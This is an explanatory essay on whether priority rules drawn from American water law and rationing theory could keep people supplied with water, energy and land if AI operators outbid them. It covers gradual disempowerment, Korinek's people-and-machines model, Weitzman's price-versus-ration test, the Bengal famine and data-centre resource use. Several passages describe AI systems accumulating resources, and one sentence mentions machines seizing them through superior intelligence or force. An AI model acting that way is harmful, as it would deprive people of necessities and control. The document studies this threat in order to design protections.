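# Priority rules that could protect human claims on water, energy and land in an AI economy

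## What it means to hold a claim on a scarce resource

Priority rules settle whose claim on a resource comes first when there is not enough to satisfy every claim. Courts and legislatures in the western United States have applied such rules to rivers since the gold rush of 1849. AI operators (the firms that own and run AI systems, and any AI systems that come to hold and spend money themselves) may come to earn far more than most people, and could then outbid them for water, energy and land. A rule that gives some human claims priority over bids might keep people supplied.

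### Gradual disempowerment

Gradual disempowerment is the loss of human influence and income that could follow as AI replaces people in the economy, the state and culture, without any sudden takeover. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) observes that economies and governments serve people fairly well partly because they depend on people. In the United States, payments for labour make up about 60% of GDP and consumer spending about 70%. Workers earn money because their work is useful, and firms make what workers will buy. If AI does the work instead, income no longer goes mainly to workers, and firms have less reason to cater to them. A government funded by taxes on AI profits also has less reason to give its citizens a say. These losses reinforce one another because economic power buys influence over policy and culture. In the paper's definition, people end up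 "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes."

This is a disputed forecast. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises this scenario and a similar one, both of which assume that AI progress continues uninterrupted while people gradually lose influence. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sets a stricter test for permanent disempowerment, under which people must lose both their influence and every realistic means of ever regaining it. By that test, people could remain numerous and prosperous and still be disempowered.

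Prosperity without influence is close to what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. People keep their purchasing power, perhaps through shares, government payments or a basic income, but command a shrinking part of a growing economy. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy around them looks rich.

When people's share of total income falls, whether they can still afford necessities depends on prices. Suppose people earn 60 out of a total income of 100, and spend 20 on water, energy and housing. The economy then grows tenfold, to 1,000, while their income doubles to 120, so their share drops from 60% to 12%. If prices have not changed, they are twice as rich as before, and their loss is only relative. But if the same water, energy and housing now cost seven times as much, the bill is 140, which they cannot pay.

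Priority rules address the first route to absolute loss that Kulveit and colleagues describe, which is competition for land, energy and raw materials. Kulveit and colleagues also describe an economy so devoted to AI activity that nobody maintains the supply chains people live on. A guaranteed quantity of water would not help much there if no firm still made pumps and pipes. It would also do little about relative loss, since a household can have all the water it needs and still have no say in anything else.

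### How a price rations water

A fixed resource is an input, such as land or the flow of a river, whose supply nobody can expand quickly or at all. Bakers respond to higher bread prices by baking more, but higher water prices in a dry month don't add water to the river, so the price rises until enough buyers drop out.

Suppose a seller has one lot of 10 cubic metres of water, a month's supply for a household. The household can spare 50 dollars. The other bidder is a firm that cools its computers with water and could cool them with air instead, at an extra cost of 80 dollars. The bidding climbs, the household drops out at 50, and the firm takes the lot for 51. Had the firm lost, it would have paid the 80 dollars and carried on. The household has no substitute for water. (If delivery costs the seller 5 dollars, the other 46 are scarcity rent: income from owning a fixed resource, above the cost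 of supplying it.)

The household's need was greater, so why was its bid lower? Martin Weitzman (1977), in *Is the Price System or Rationing More Effective...?*, modelled buyers who differ in two ways: in how much they need a good, and in what an extra dollar is worth to them. Call the worth of an extra dollar λ. It is high for a poor buyer, who must take the dollar out of food or rent, and low for a rich one. For a single lot of water, the model's logic comes down to this:

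highest bid = benefit from the water ÷ λ

Suppose the water would bring a household 1,000 units of benefit and the household's λ is 20, so it bids up to 50 dollars. The water would bring a firm's owner 160 units, and the owner's λ is 2, so the firm bids up to 80 dollars. The firm gets the water, even though its owner benefits less than a sixth as much as the household would. If a dollar mattered as little to the household as it does to the owner, the household's λ would also be 2, and it would win by bidding up to 500 dollars.

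Prices can still be a good way to share things out. The usual argument for them, as Weitzman sets it out, is that they sort buyers automatically, while a ration gives some people more than they want and others too little. The reply is that this sorting may reflect money as much as need. Weitzman saw a good deal of truth in both arguments, and which matters more depends on the good. Piotr Dworczak (2024), in *Inequality and Market Design*, points out that willingness to pay reflects both taste for the good and ability to pay for it. Prices work well when buyers differ mainly in their tastes. Dworczak suspects that ability to pay distorts bids most for expensive things that meet basic needs, such as housing and health care. Water is cheap in most places today, so it does not quite fit that description, but it would if AI operators bid up its price.

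A priority rule changes the order in which claims are met. For example, a household gets its 10 cubic metres of water before an auction opens, and firms then bid for the rest.

### Riparian rights and prior appropriation

American water law has two main rules for deciding who has a claim on a river. The older is the riparian right, a right to use water that comes with owning land beside it. The eastern states took it from English common law. Justice Joseph Story gave a classic American statement of it in *Tyler v. Wilkinson* (1827), a dispute among mill owners on the Pawtucket River, between Massachusetts and Rhode Island. The mills at a dam built in 1718 wanted to take the water they needed first, leaving only the surplus for the mills on a side channel called Sergeant's Trench. Story held that all owners along a river have equal rights. Each may make reasonable use of the flow so long as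 the others suffer no injury, and being first to take water "confers no exclusive right." However, twenty years of uninterrupted exclusive use did create a right, so the trench mills kept the quantity that had usually flowed to them, even in dry seasons, but could take no more.

Prior appropriation gives the strongest right to water to the earliest user, regardless of who owns the land. Users with earlier dates hold senior rights, later ones hold junior rights, and in a shortage the most junior user must stop first. Riparian owners, whose rights come from owning land beside the water, instead share a shortage among themselves. Prior appropriation began in the gold camps of California and Colorado and in Colorado's early irrigation settlements. Miners often worked claims on public land far from any stream, so a rule that favoured riverside owners was no use to them. They posted a notice, dug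 a ditch and treated the water, like the gold, as belonging to whoever got there first. California's legislature gave the custom the force of law in 1851.

The two systems suit different climates. According to the American Bar Association, riparian law prevails roughly east of Kansas City, where rain is plentiful and shortages are rare and brief, while nine arid western states abandoned it for prior appropriation. Other states mix the two, including California, where riparian owners generally rank ahead of appropriators.

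The two systems differ, but the difference is easy to overstate. *The Future of Prior Appropriation in the New West* (A. Dan Tarlock, 2001) cites an earlier scholar's close reading of riparian cases, in which courts generally found that the existing use was the reasonable one. Story's twenty-year exception already favored existing uses. Under either system, people who have built a mill or planted an orchard that relies on a supply of water tend to keep that supply.

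Under both systems the holder has a right to use water but does not own it. Story wrote that a riverside owner has "no property in the water itself", only the use of it as it passes. The California Supreme Court took the same view in *Eddy v. Simpson* (1853), a dispute between miners. One group had dammed Shady Creek. A second group brought in water from two other places, which drained into the creek after they used it. The second group built a dam upstream of the first and at times took the whole flow, arguing that they were only collecting the water they had added. The court held that a right in water lies in the advantage of using it, and that the second group had lost their interest in this water when it left their possession. The first group won because they had possessed the creek first.

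The doctrine has a practical basis, since nobody can follow a particular gallon down a river, but it also leaves the state with considerable authority. *The Water Rights Process*, from California's State Water Board, calls water rights property, but property that authorises a use. The Board's *Water Rights 101* (2024) starts from the principle that all water belongs to the people of the state. A right there has a source, an amount, a season, and a place and purpose of use, and a permit holder must ask before changing the place or purpose. If the household in the auction had such a right, it would have a claim to 10 cubic metres each month, not a stored supply of water. The claim would be worth something only while the river runs and someone makes the other users respect it.

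### Five questions to ask of a priority rule

Whether that household actually gets its water depends on five features of the rule.

The protection a claim gives depends on how the rule ranks it, how large it is, whether the holder can sell it or lose it in other ways, and who enforces it. A rule can rank claims by date, purpose or ownership of land, and a household that comes first on one of these grounds may come last on another. A first claim to a litre of water a day is too small to protect anyone, but an unlimited first claim can leave nothing for others. Allowing sales lets a poor household raise money from its claim, but it also gives a rich buyer a way around the rule. A holder may also lose a claim without selling it, by leaving the water unused or because an official reopens the matter. Even a secure claim against a powerful neighbour means little if the holder must pay for the lawsuit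 to enforce it alone.

California uses both systems, so their answers are easy to compare. The answers below draw mainly on the State Water Board, and the entry on disuse comes from the University of Nebraska's *Primary Water Rights Systems in the United States*.

| | Riparian right | Appropriative right (permits since 1914) |
|---|---|---|
| Ground | Owning land beside the water; owners generally rank equally | Date of the permit application |
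| Size | A share of the natural flow, with no fixed figure and no right to store water for the dry season | A stated maximum, limited to what the project needs |
| Sale | Passes to the buyer of the land | Possible with the Board's approval, if no other legal user suffers injury and fish and wildlife suffer no unreasonable harm |
| Loss | A parcel cut off from the stream generally loses it; disuse alone does not end it | The Board can revoke it for broken conditions; the holder may forfeit it through disuse |
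| Enforcement | Courts; the Board investigates waste and unreasonable use | The Board, through orders and fines, and the courts |

Neither riparian nor appropriative rights depend on need. A riparian owner qualifies by holding land and an appropriator by applying early, so a data centre that bought riverside land or filed first would rank ahead of a family that did neither. Households are protected only if another part of the law protects them or they happened to be there first.

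### Why water law is a useful record

Water law provides a long run of cases that the debate about AI otherwise lacks. Many users draw on the same river, so when one takes more, another has less. Everyone needs drinking water, and recurring droughts repeatedly test the rules. The rules have also had to absorb industries that their makers did not foresee. The judges in *Eddy v. Simpson* described their questions as novel and thought it safer to apply settled principles as far as possible. In the twentieth century, as Tarlock recounts, hydroelectric companies fitted into the system by using water high in the mountains before it reached the farms.

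Some newcomers had more money than the people already there. In the American West, these were mostly cities. According to Tarlock, they first used water that irrigators did not need, then brought it from farther away, as Los Angeles did from the farming country of the Owens Valley. When Arizona required new developments to show a hundred years' supply of water, municipal suppliers rushed to buy farmers' water rights in remote counties. Over time, cities gained what Tarlock calls a "super-preference", which rested partly on law and partly on superior resources.

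Tarlock's history shows that written priority rules can differ from practice. Steve Reynolds, the State Engineer in charge of New Mexico's water, reportedly thought priority by date was a silly way to share a shortage and disregarded it. Elsewhere, reservoirs made strict enforcement less necessary, and by 2001 Tarlock thought priority was used more as a threat in negotiations than as a regular practice.

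The cities are an imperfect stand-in for AI operators, though. They were rich, but they were also full of voters who needed water to live, and no politician was going to cut off a large city's water to honour a farmer's earlier claim. The history of western cities is therefore weaker evidence about how a contest like the auction above would end, where people in need face a richer bidder.

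## The argument that AI systems could outbid people

The household that lost its water at auction lost one lot to one firm. For most people to end up in the same position, five things would have to be true:

1. AI systems can do most paid work as well as people and more cheaply, so wages fall.
2. People and AI systems need some of the same fixed resources.
3. AI operators earn more from each extra unit of those resources than people can pay for it.
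4. People's other income, from investments, property and government payments, does not keep up with the price of necessities.
5. Governments do not correct the result.

If any of these premises is false, most people keep their supply. A premise can also be true of one resource and false of another, so the argument could hold for electricity but fail for water in the same place.

Kulveit and colleagues count this competition among the routes to absolute disempowerment. They add that if AI systems can use land, energy and raw materials more efficiently than people do, there will be economic pressure to move those resources away from human uses. They give no dates or quantities.

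David Duvenaud, who co-wrote the paper, gave a longer version of the argument in an interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours. In this scenario, goods and services first get much cheaper, and people may live comfortably for a long time while the machine economy grows around them. The danger comes later, when that economy has doubled so many times that some basic resource, perhaps land or power, runs short again. Duvenaud imagines ten to a hundred people living in luxury on one acre, when the same land and energy could run perhaps millions of virtual beings. The rest of society comes to see this as "criminally decadent." The threat is partly political, because a landowner who refuses every bid must still pay property tax, and Duvenaud notes that such taxes already push some older people out of houses larger than they need. Duvenaud concedes having no "slam-dunk story" for why people would fail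 to keep even a small rent forever.

### Would wages fall?

In a competitive market, a worker's wage equals what one more worker adds to output. Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, applies this to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Barnett defines as technology that can substitute for people in every kind of work. Output Y depends on technology A, labour L, capital K and land W:

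Y = A × L^a × K^b × W^c, where a + b + c = 1

AGI adds to the labour supply because each new computer can run more AI workers. Factories and tools can multiply too, but land cannot, so each worker has less land to work with. Suppose output follows a Cobb-Douglas production function with exponents of 0.6 for labour, 0.3 for capital and 0.1 for land. If labour and capital both grow a hundredfold, wages fall by 37%. A 58% improvement in technology, which AGI might well deliver, would cancel that fall.

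Wages therefore depend on whether invention can keep ahead of scarcity. Barnett thinks it could for many years but not forever, since even 1% growth a year would multiply productivity by about 10^129 over 30,000 years. Once invention slows, wages fall towards the cost of running an AI worker, which may be less than the cost of feeding a person. Barnett guesses a 1 in 3 chance that wages will fall below subsistence within 20 years, and a 2 in 3 chance within 100. Physical limits on invention are unlikely to matter within 20 years, so the first figure depends more on AI workers multiplying faster than railways and factories. AI could help to remove that bottleneck.

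Forecasts for the next few years are much milder. Anthropic's *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* includes an extreme case in which US output is 32% higher by 2030, wages in cognitive jobs are 11.5% below where they would have been without AI, and wages in other jobs grow faster. Garicano (2025), in *The Economics of Superabundant AI*, called the evidence mixed, although early-career employment was falling in the jobs most exposed to AI. Healthy wages today would not rule out a later collapse, though. In a talk published as *The economics of transformative AI*, the economist Anton Korinek says wages would probably rise until automation passes some threshold and then suddenly collapse.

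Comparative advantage is the usual reason for thinking that people will keep well-paid work. Someone has a comparative advantage in a task if they give up less than others do by spending time on it, even if they are worse at it. *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, a post by the economist Noah Smith on his blog Noahpinion, gives an example. A certain amount of computing power could produce $1,000 of value by conducting a medical appointment, while a human doctor could produce $200. The same computing power could produce $2,000 by doing electrical engineering, so it makes sense to use the AI for engineering and leave the appointment to the doctor.

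Barnett points out that comparative advantage guarantees gains from trade but not that they will be large, so wages could still be too low to buy food. In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) finds that wages in an AGI economy converge to the opportunity cost of the computing power needed to do the same work, so people earn a lot if that computing power is expensive and little if it is cheap.

Much therefore depends on what limits the supply of computing. Noahpinion suggests that chip factories may be the limit, since the cost of building one doubles about every four years. People don't need chip factories to live, so in that case they would keep their land and energy and sell their labour at a good price. If energy is the limit, AI operators can turn more of it into more AI, and people have to compete with them for it. Horses lost out in this way because, although they were still good at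 pulling things, the urban land and human effort that went into keeping them became more valuable elsewhere. Noahpinion concludes that the real economic danger is AI taking the land and energy that people need, and favours legal limits to prevent that. The best-known case for optimism about wages thus depends on something like a priority rule if energy is the limit.

### Korinek's model of people and machines

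Suppose that AI systems do compete with people for a fixed resource. Korinek (2018), in *Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus*, models this by treating people and machines alike. Both supply labour, and both use up part of what the economy produces to maintain themselves. If either group gets more than its upkeep, its numbers grow, and if it gets less, they shrink. Thomas Malthus described human populations this way in 1798. In the simplest version, output is

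Y = T^a × (Ah·Lh + Am·Lm)^(1−a)

T is the fixed resource, say land. Lh and Lm are the numbers of people and machines, and Ah and Am are their productivities. The exponent a is the share of output that goes to landowners as rent, and the rest goes to labour.

Let a = 1/2 and T = 1, and let one machine do the work of four people, so Ah = 1 and Am = 4. Each person and each machine needs 1 unit of output to keep going. Population is in arbitrary units, so 1 could mean one village or a billion people. Without machines, output is the square root of the population, and the economy supports a population of 1, which gets half its income from wages and half from rent.

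If machines are added and people own all the land, machines multiply until one more adds only its own upkeep to output. Total labour, L, is now Lh + 4Lm. One more machine adds 2/√L, which equals its upkeep of 1 when L is 4. Output is then √4 = 2, which is enough for two people and machines in total. The only combination that also gives L = 4 is 4/3 people and 2/3 machines. The economy therefore supports a third more people than it did without machines, even though a human wage has dropped to a quarter of subsistence, because people live mainly on their rents.

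If the machines own the land instead, they multiply to 4. Total labour is 16, output is 4, and a person could earn only 1/8 of what it takes to live. Nobody survives on wages. Korinek's framework also covers shared ownership, and an even split leaves fewer people than there were before the machines came:

| Who owns the land | People supported | Machines | Output | Human wage (subsistence = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
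| People, with no machines | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| People | 4/3 | 2/3 | 2 | 1/4 |
| Half people, half machines | 0.93 | 2.18 | 3.11 | 0.16 |
| Machines | 0 | 4 | 4 | 1/8 |

Better machines make ownership matter even more. If one machine does the work of 40 people, the human wage is 1/40 of subsistence when people own the land and 1/80 when machines do. Nobody could live on either wage. But the population of landowning people would be about 10.3, or, if it stayed at 1, each person would have about ten times what they need.

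Korinek shows that as machines keep improving, human wages and human numbers both fall towards zero unless one of three conditions is met:

- AI systems have no property rights of their own, so people receive all the rents.
- AI systems have no use for any of the fixed resources that go into the things people consume.
- Human labour remains essential for making something that AI systems cannot do without.

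Priority rules affect the first condition because they could keep some of the resource in human hands even if AI systems can own the rest. *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy* (Korinek, 2018), a later version of the work, includes a similar idea among its possible policies, a "human reservation" of restricted property rights that go to people. It also describes how machines might come to own resources. They could earn and save more than people do because they are more productive and more patient, or they could take resources outside the market through superior intelligence or force. A reservation would help if machines gained resources by saving, but would help much less if they used force.

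AI systems do not need legal personhood for the model to apply. Korinek suggests that large technology companies already resemble the model's machines, because they absorb resources to maintain and improve themselves and their shareholders have little control over them. Unlike a machine that owned itself, however, a company still pays dividends to people. The model also treats population crudely, since people do not have more children whenever their income rises. The numbers in the table are therefore best read as a measure of how much human life the economy could support.

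### When scarcity rents rise

In Korinek's model, everything is produced using the fixed resource, so rent rises with output. Song (2026) finds in *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* that cheaper automated goods do not always push up rents.

Song's economy has three goods: an automated good, a fixed resource such as land, and a general-purpose good in which people quote all prices. There is a total amount M of the general-purpose good. Producers can turn some of it into the automated good, and people consume the rest. Let X be the quantity of the automated good and q its price, so that qX is total spending on it. Let S be the quantity of the fixed resource and p its price. Then

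pS = (β/γ) × (M − qX)

where β and γ measure how much people value the fixed resource and the general-purpose good. The left side is the total scarcity rent. It rises only when spending on the automated good falls.

Suppose M is 100 and β equals γ. People spend 60 on automated goods, so rents are 40. Automation then cuts the price of those goods by 90%. If people buy five times as many, they spend 30, and rents rise to 70. If they buy twelve times as many, they spend 72, and rents fall to 28. A lower price does not always raise rents, because people may buy so many more automated goods that they have less left to spend on land.

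Which of these happens depends on how quickly people tire of the automated good. Song measures this with a curvature parameter, ρ, which is roughly the percentage by which the value of one more unit falls when consumption rises by 1%. In an economy where everyone is alike, rents rise if ρ is above 1, stay the same if it equals 1, and fall if it is below 1. When Song simulated a very large improvement in productivity, the price of the fixed resource rose from about 2.8 to 9.9 with ρ at 1.8, and fell from about 3.8 to almost nothing with ρ at 0.6.

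This is a good reason to doubt that AI must raise the price of land, but Song's question differs somewhat from Korinek's. Producers in Song's model use none of the fixed resource to make the automated good, whereas real AI operators need land and electricity to produce anything. When operators spend more on data centres, they use some of the money to bid directly for things that people also need, and the model leaves this out. It also has only one fixed resource and includes little about labour. Song notes that the results could differ if people need several scarce resources together.

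How much AI operators can bid depends partly on what they earn from computing. Song compares two ways computing might be scarce. If the number of computers is fixed but each keeps getting more productive, the rent on computers falls almost to zero. If there is a hard limit on how much computing anyone can deliver, the rent persists, and in one simulation it rose from 446 to 607. So AI operators could earn little from powerful technology if competition and better software keep driving its price down. To outbid people for long, they need something that keeps their earnings up, such as market power or a limited number of grid connections.

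### Would owning things protect people?

People have income besides wages. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) expect full automation to make wages collapse but leave most people much better off, partly because of investment income. The three run Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work, so they have an interest in this conclusion. But Korinek's second case has the same result, with wages falling below subsistence while landowners do well.

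Song gives a formula for how much of the fixed resource each person ends up with, once spending on automated goods has settled:

share of the resource used = (1 − δ) × share of purchasing power + δ × share of the resource owned

Purchasing power here excludes rent from the fixed resource, and δ is β/(β + γ), the weight people put on the resource. Suppose δ = 1/2 and people as a whole have 5% of purchasing power and own 60% of the land. They would use 32.5% of the land, compared with 2.5% if they owned none. Ownership can make up for much of the lost income, but the owners in this example still rent out nearly half of their land because AI operators can pay so much for it.

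The formula also shows why an average across people can mislead. A rise in rents makes landlords richer and tenants poorer, so whether ownership protects a particular household depends on what that household owns. In one of Song's simulations, the same people held the cash and the land, and sharing out the land equally halved inequality in access. In another, people with little cash owned most of the land, which exactly offset their lack of cash, so the same reform made access less equal.

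Owning land is not always enough either. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Duvenaud gives the example of the English aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution, who owned the land, had the political connections and knew many of the entrepreneurs. They mostly missed out on the new wealth and, as far as Duvenaud understands, ended up slightly poorer in absolute terms. The owners of today's assets may likewise not own tomorrow's. But the example fits poorly with the argument about scarcity, because the aristocrats lost ground as land became less of a bottleneck. Britain was importing more of its food, and ordinary people could eat more cheaply.

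### More supply

Higher prices encourage people to find more of a resource or to use less of it. If a desalination plant can turn seawater into fresh water for 2 dollars a cubic metre, nobody on that coast has to pay much more than that for long. The household with 50 dollars to spend on its 10 cubic metres could still afford them, however rich the other bidders were. Solar panels could limit the price of electricity in a similar way.

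These methods mostly swap one scarce resource for another. Desalination takes about 3 to 4 kilowatt-hours per cubic metre, so the household's monthly supply would need some 30 to 40 kilowatt-hours, which is affordable as long as electricity is. Solar power needs land, and the amount of land on Earth is nearly fixed. Cooling systems that use little water often use more electricity. New supply can prevent a shortage of water alone, but it helps less when bidders are also competing for energy and land.

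Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Duvenaud, asked why AI systems would squeeze people out when space has far more energy and material than Earth. Reserving even half of the Earth for people, he said, would take up a negligible fraction of what is available in the solar system. Duvenaud replied that someone has to be able to make and keep that promise. A unified city government might protect a neighboring forest for the monkeys that live there. If the city grows piecemeal, whoever lives beside the forest has a strong reason to take the next bit of it, even when land is abundant elsewhere. Similarly, AI operators would have a strong reason to take the resources people use on Earth, however much is available in space, unless some authority could reserve those resources for people.

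### What data centres use now

Data centres, the warehouses of servers that run AI, already compete for water, energy and land. They use water directly, mostly to cool servers, and indirectly, at the power stations that supply their electricity. Water Foundation's *Water & Data Centers* puts direct use in the United States at 17 to 19 billion gallons a year (64 to 72 billion litres), and reports projections of 60 to 110 billion gallons by 2030. Indirect use is much larger. One analysis put it at 211 billion gallons in 2023.

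A single data centre can have a large local effect. The average one uses about 2 million litres of water a day, as much as 6,500 households, according to an International Energy Agency report cited in KJZZ's *AI-driven data centers are growing in the drought-stricken Mountain West, analysis finds* (2025). Individual sites use from 50,000 to 5 million gallons a day (about 190,000 to 19 million litres). Two-thirds of the data centres built in the United States since 2022 are in areas of high water stress.

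Phoenix, Arizona, is a good test of the argument because it has a desert climate, a shrinking river and one of the country's largest clusters of data centres. Ceres, a sustainability group, estimates that data centres there used about 385 million gallons of water a year and might eventually use 3.8 billion, according to the news site Grist. Even the larger figure is less than half a percent of all the water the region used in 2024, while agriculture takes about 35%. Sarah Porter, who directs a water policy centre at Arizona State University, told Phoenix New Times that the Ceres report had major flaws. State figures show that industrial water use in the area held steady for several years.

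Ceres estimated that power stations serving data centres in Arizona could come to use 14.5 billion gallons of water a year, nearly four times as much as the data centres themselves. Many of those stations are in rural areas that may depend on groundwater. The real figure is hard to check because utilities do not have to publish much about their water use, as Hager (2026) reported in *Arizona data centers drive up water demand*.

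Data centres have not caused the shortage on the Colorado River, which supplies 40 million people. Researchers interviewed for Tucson Weekly's *'No Extra Water'* (2026) said the same, but added "for now." The timing supports them, since water use was low during the AI boom. *The Colorado River Water Supply Crisis in a Few Graphs* (Schmidt, Castle and colleagues, 2026) found that the river's Lower Basin, which includes Arizona, used less water in 2023 to 2025 than in any earlier year since 2010, and it forecast similarly low use for 2026. PBS News' *Colorado River plan to cut water amid drought brings uncertainty* attributes the river's decline to climate change, demand and overuse. The Brockovich Report, a campaigning newsletter, objects that the new federal plan for sharing the river does not mention data centres. This is a fair criticism of the planning for growth, but it doesn't show that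 data centres caused the present shortage.

Noahpinion points out that the river offers an older example of the mechanism. Under the market, most of its water goes to farming companies growing crops for richer people far away, which sometimes leaves nearby households short. Porter's milder worry is that if Phoenix commits water to data centres, it may not have that water later for something it would rather have, such as a brewery.

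Electricity fits the argument better. Data centres used about 4.4% of US electricity, according to a Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimate discussed on KJZZ (2025), and the laboratory projected that their share would reach 6.7% to 12% by 2028. In Axios' *Arizona emerges as test case for AI's energy and water crunch* (2026), a state utility regulator says that within four to five years Arizona must double a power system that took more than a century to build, and asks how to avoid charging existing customers for the expansion.

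In 2024 a developer took over the 2,000-acre site of a stalled housing project in Buckeye, a suburb of Phoenix, and began turning it into a $20 billion data centre complex. The site might have held around 2,000 homes, but the developer displaced no residents, and the mayor told Grist that the complex would use less water than the homes would have. The mayor added that water was no longer the difficulty and that "the trick now is getting enough power."

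Governments have also stepped in, at least locally. In the first three months of 2026, local campaigns led to the cancellation of 20 proposed data centres worth about 41 billion dollars, and by early 2026 legislators in at least 11 states had introduced bills to pause construction, according to the Water Foundation. Phoenix, Mesa and Avondale cap the water that an industrial site can use and make developers buy extra supplies if they want more. These governments still depend on people's votes and work, which might change as AI takes over more of the economy. Even now, their responses have limits. When Tucson's city council rejected a data centre called Project Blue, the developer switched to a cooling system that uses no water and won approval from the surrounding county instead. The data centre will still need electricity and land.

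## Giving people money or guaranteeing them a quantity

A government could give people enough money to bid against data centres instead of limiting what data centres may take. With another 50 dollars, the household in the auction would have outbid the firm. Unlike a claim to water, money can also be spent on whatever the household lacks most. Anyone who argues for ranking claims therefore has to explain what extra income would fail to do.

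### The Bengal famine of 1943

The economist Amartya Sen's study of the Bengal famine is the best-known account of people losing a necessity because others could pay more. Its central idea is entitlement, meaning all the combinations of goods that a person can legally obtain with what they have. *The Entitlement Approach to Famine* (Osmani, 1993) explains that people start with an endowment, such as land, tools or the ability to work, and convert it into goods at rates that depend on harvests, wages, prices and state benefits. A fisherman can starve because he loses his boat, or because he keeps it but his catch buys less rice. A person's entitlement includes unemployment benefits, which the law promises, but not charity.

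About three million people died in the Bengal famine, which Sen called a boom famine in *Poverty and Famines* (1981). British war spending pushed up the price of rice, while custom held down the money wages of landless labourers. In some areas, a labourer's wage bought two-thirds less rice within a few months, according to Vijay Joshi's review of the book in the London Review of Books. People in Calcutta did well out of the boom, but much of the rural labouring class had no part in it and lost out in what Sen called "the food battle" in *Food, Economics and Entitlements*, a 1985 lecture.

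The kind of income people had also mattered. Sharecroppers owned no land either, but they received part of the crop and suffered relatively little. Calcutta's residents could buy subsidised rations, while labourers had only money. This favours guaranteeing people a quantity when prices are rising. But a share of the crop shrinks when the harvest fails, and a labourer on a fixed wage may be better off in that case if prices hold steady.

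Sen's critics dispute how much food there was. Sen held that the food supply in 1943 was only slightly lower than in 1942 and at least 11% higher than in 1941, when there was no famine. Ó Gráda (2010), in *Sufficiency and Sufficiency and Sufficiency*, thinks the shortage was real. In February 1943 a Bengal minister estimated the rice crop at 6.9 million tons, against a need of 9.3 million. Even a normal crop of 9 million tons provided less than 2,000 calories a day for a grown man. Officials blamed hoarders, and in August they sent 2,850 officers to search 250,000 premises in Calcutta and neighbouring Howrah. The officers found about a month's food for the city. An earlier search of the countryside had found some 300,000 tons, but hardly any of it was surplus.

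Bowbrick, another critic, doubts that richer people could have eaten enough to starve the rest. If a tenth of the population had raised its daily ration from 14 ounces to 17, total demand would have risen by only 1.8%, according to *Professor Sen's explanations examined*. Nobody carried out a sample survey of Bengal's rice until after the famine, so the size of the shortfall remains uncertain. The failed searches make it hard to believe there was plenty. But Sen's analysis explains why labourers died while people in Calcutta ate, which a shortage alone does not.

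The dispute matters because money helps only if there is something to buy. Sen distinguishes a person's "pull" (their ability to pay) from the supplier's "response". Cash restores pull, and private traders may move food faster than officials can. People can also collect money without leaving home for a relief camp. Food handouts work faster in an acute famine, and they are harder for officials to steal and for traders to exploit. If Bengal had enough rice, money would have brought some of it to the labourers. If it was a quarter short, money would mostly have changed who went hungry unless more rice came in from outside, and the war cabinet in London refused to provide the ships for that.

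A fixed resource is like the second case, except that when households outbid a data centre for water, the loser is a firm that may have another way to cool its machines. Cash could therefore work well in a dry valley with AI operators, as long as households receive enough of it.

### When a ration does better than a price

James Tobin, an American economist, favoured combining cash with guaranteed quantities. *On Limiting the Domain of Inequality* (Dimand, 2003) describes a programme of means-tested cash payments, which leave markets free to set prices, and equal distribution, outside the market, of goods essential to life. In his 1970 article of the same title, Tobin called the second idea specific egalitarianism, under which a society can accept large differences in income but not let them decide who gets a few essential things.

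Tobin also stressed that the choice between prices and quotas depends on how much supply grows when the price rises. Holding down the price of bread reduces the amount produced, whereas rationing water from a river does not reduce the amount available.

Weitzman's model, which supplied the λ of the earlier auction, gives a test for when rationing gets a good to those who need it most. It assumes a fixed supply and a government that cannot tell who needs more. Each household's demand is

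quantity bought = A − B × λ × p + ε

Here p is the price, and ε is how much more or less the household needs than the average. A and B are the same for everyone, and λ, the worth of an extra dollar, averages 1. In the ideal distribution, households would get what they would buy if all incomes were equal. A price misses that ideal because incomes differ, and an equal ration misses it because needs differ. Weitzman measures each miss by its average square, which gives

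advantage of the price = V(ε) − B² × p² × V(λ)

V is the variance, a measure of spread. If the result is positive, the price does better, and if it is negative, the ration does.

Suppose there are 10 cubic metres of water per household. Half the households need 2 more than that, and half need 2 less. Half are poor, with a λ of 1.5, and half are rich, with a λ of 0.5. B is 1. In a mild month the market clears at 2 dollars a cubic metre. In a hot month every household wants 8 cubic metres more, but the supply is the same, so the price rises to 10 dollars.

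| Household | Ideal | Equal ration | Market at $2 | Market at $10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor, large need | 12 | 10 | 11 | 7 |
| Poor, small need | 8 | 10 | 7 | 3 |
| Rich, large need | 12 | 10 | 13 | 17 |
| Rich, small need | 8 | 10 | 9 | 13 |

The ration is always off by 2, while the market is off by 1 in the mild month and 5 in the hot month. In the hot month, a rich household with a small need gets almost twice as much as a poor one with a large need. Incomes are the same in both months, but the inequality matters more when the price is high.

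A government could also check a version of Weitzman's result against purchase records. The price does better if the variance in purchases among households with the same income is more than half the variance among all households. In the example, that share is 80% in the mild month and 14% in the hot one.

An AI economy could easily meet the condition about inequality. If wages collapse and people live on whatever shares and land they own, an extra dollar will be worth far more to some than to others. A basic income would narrow this gap without closing it. High prices are less certain, because Song's work on rents shows that automation can also make fixed resources cheaper. People's needs are most similar for water, since they differ little in how much they must have for drinking and washing. They differ more in how much electricity they need, because some live in hot places or depend on medical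 equipment, and more still in how much land they want.

AI operators do not fit the model, which treats every buyer as a consumer with roughly similar needs. Giving a data centre the same ration as a family would make little sense. Weitzman's argument therefore supports guaranteeing households a basic quantity, but it gives little reason to ration the rest, which firms could buy at a market price. Even a limited ration costs money to run. An extension of the model, *Which allocation system is more effective in getting a commodity* (1996), finds that a ban on resale makes rationing less efficient because the government has to pay for distribution.

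### Cash, goods and points

People usually prefer cash to goods of the same value, because they can buy the goods with it or choose something else. Song proves this for the automated good in the model, assuming that people spend in their own interest and their choices do not affect others. But if the government wants to ensure that everyone consumes a minimum amount, providing the good directly is the cheapest way, because some people given cash will spend it on other things and fall below the minimum. In a simulation of 500 people, guaranteed provision raised the lowest consumption from 2 units to 5, but it also reduced people's welfare as they themselves judged it.

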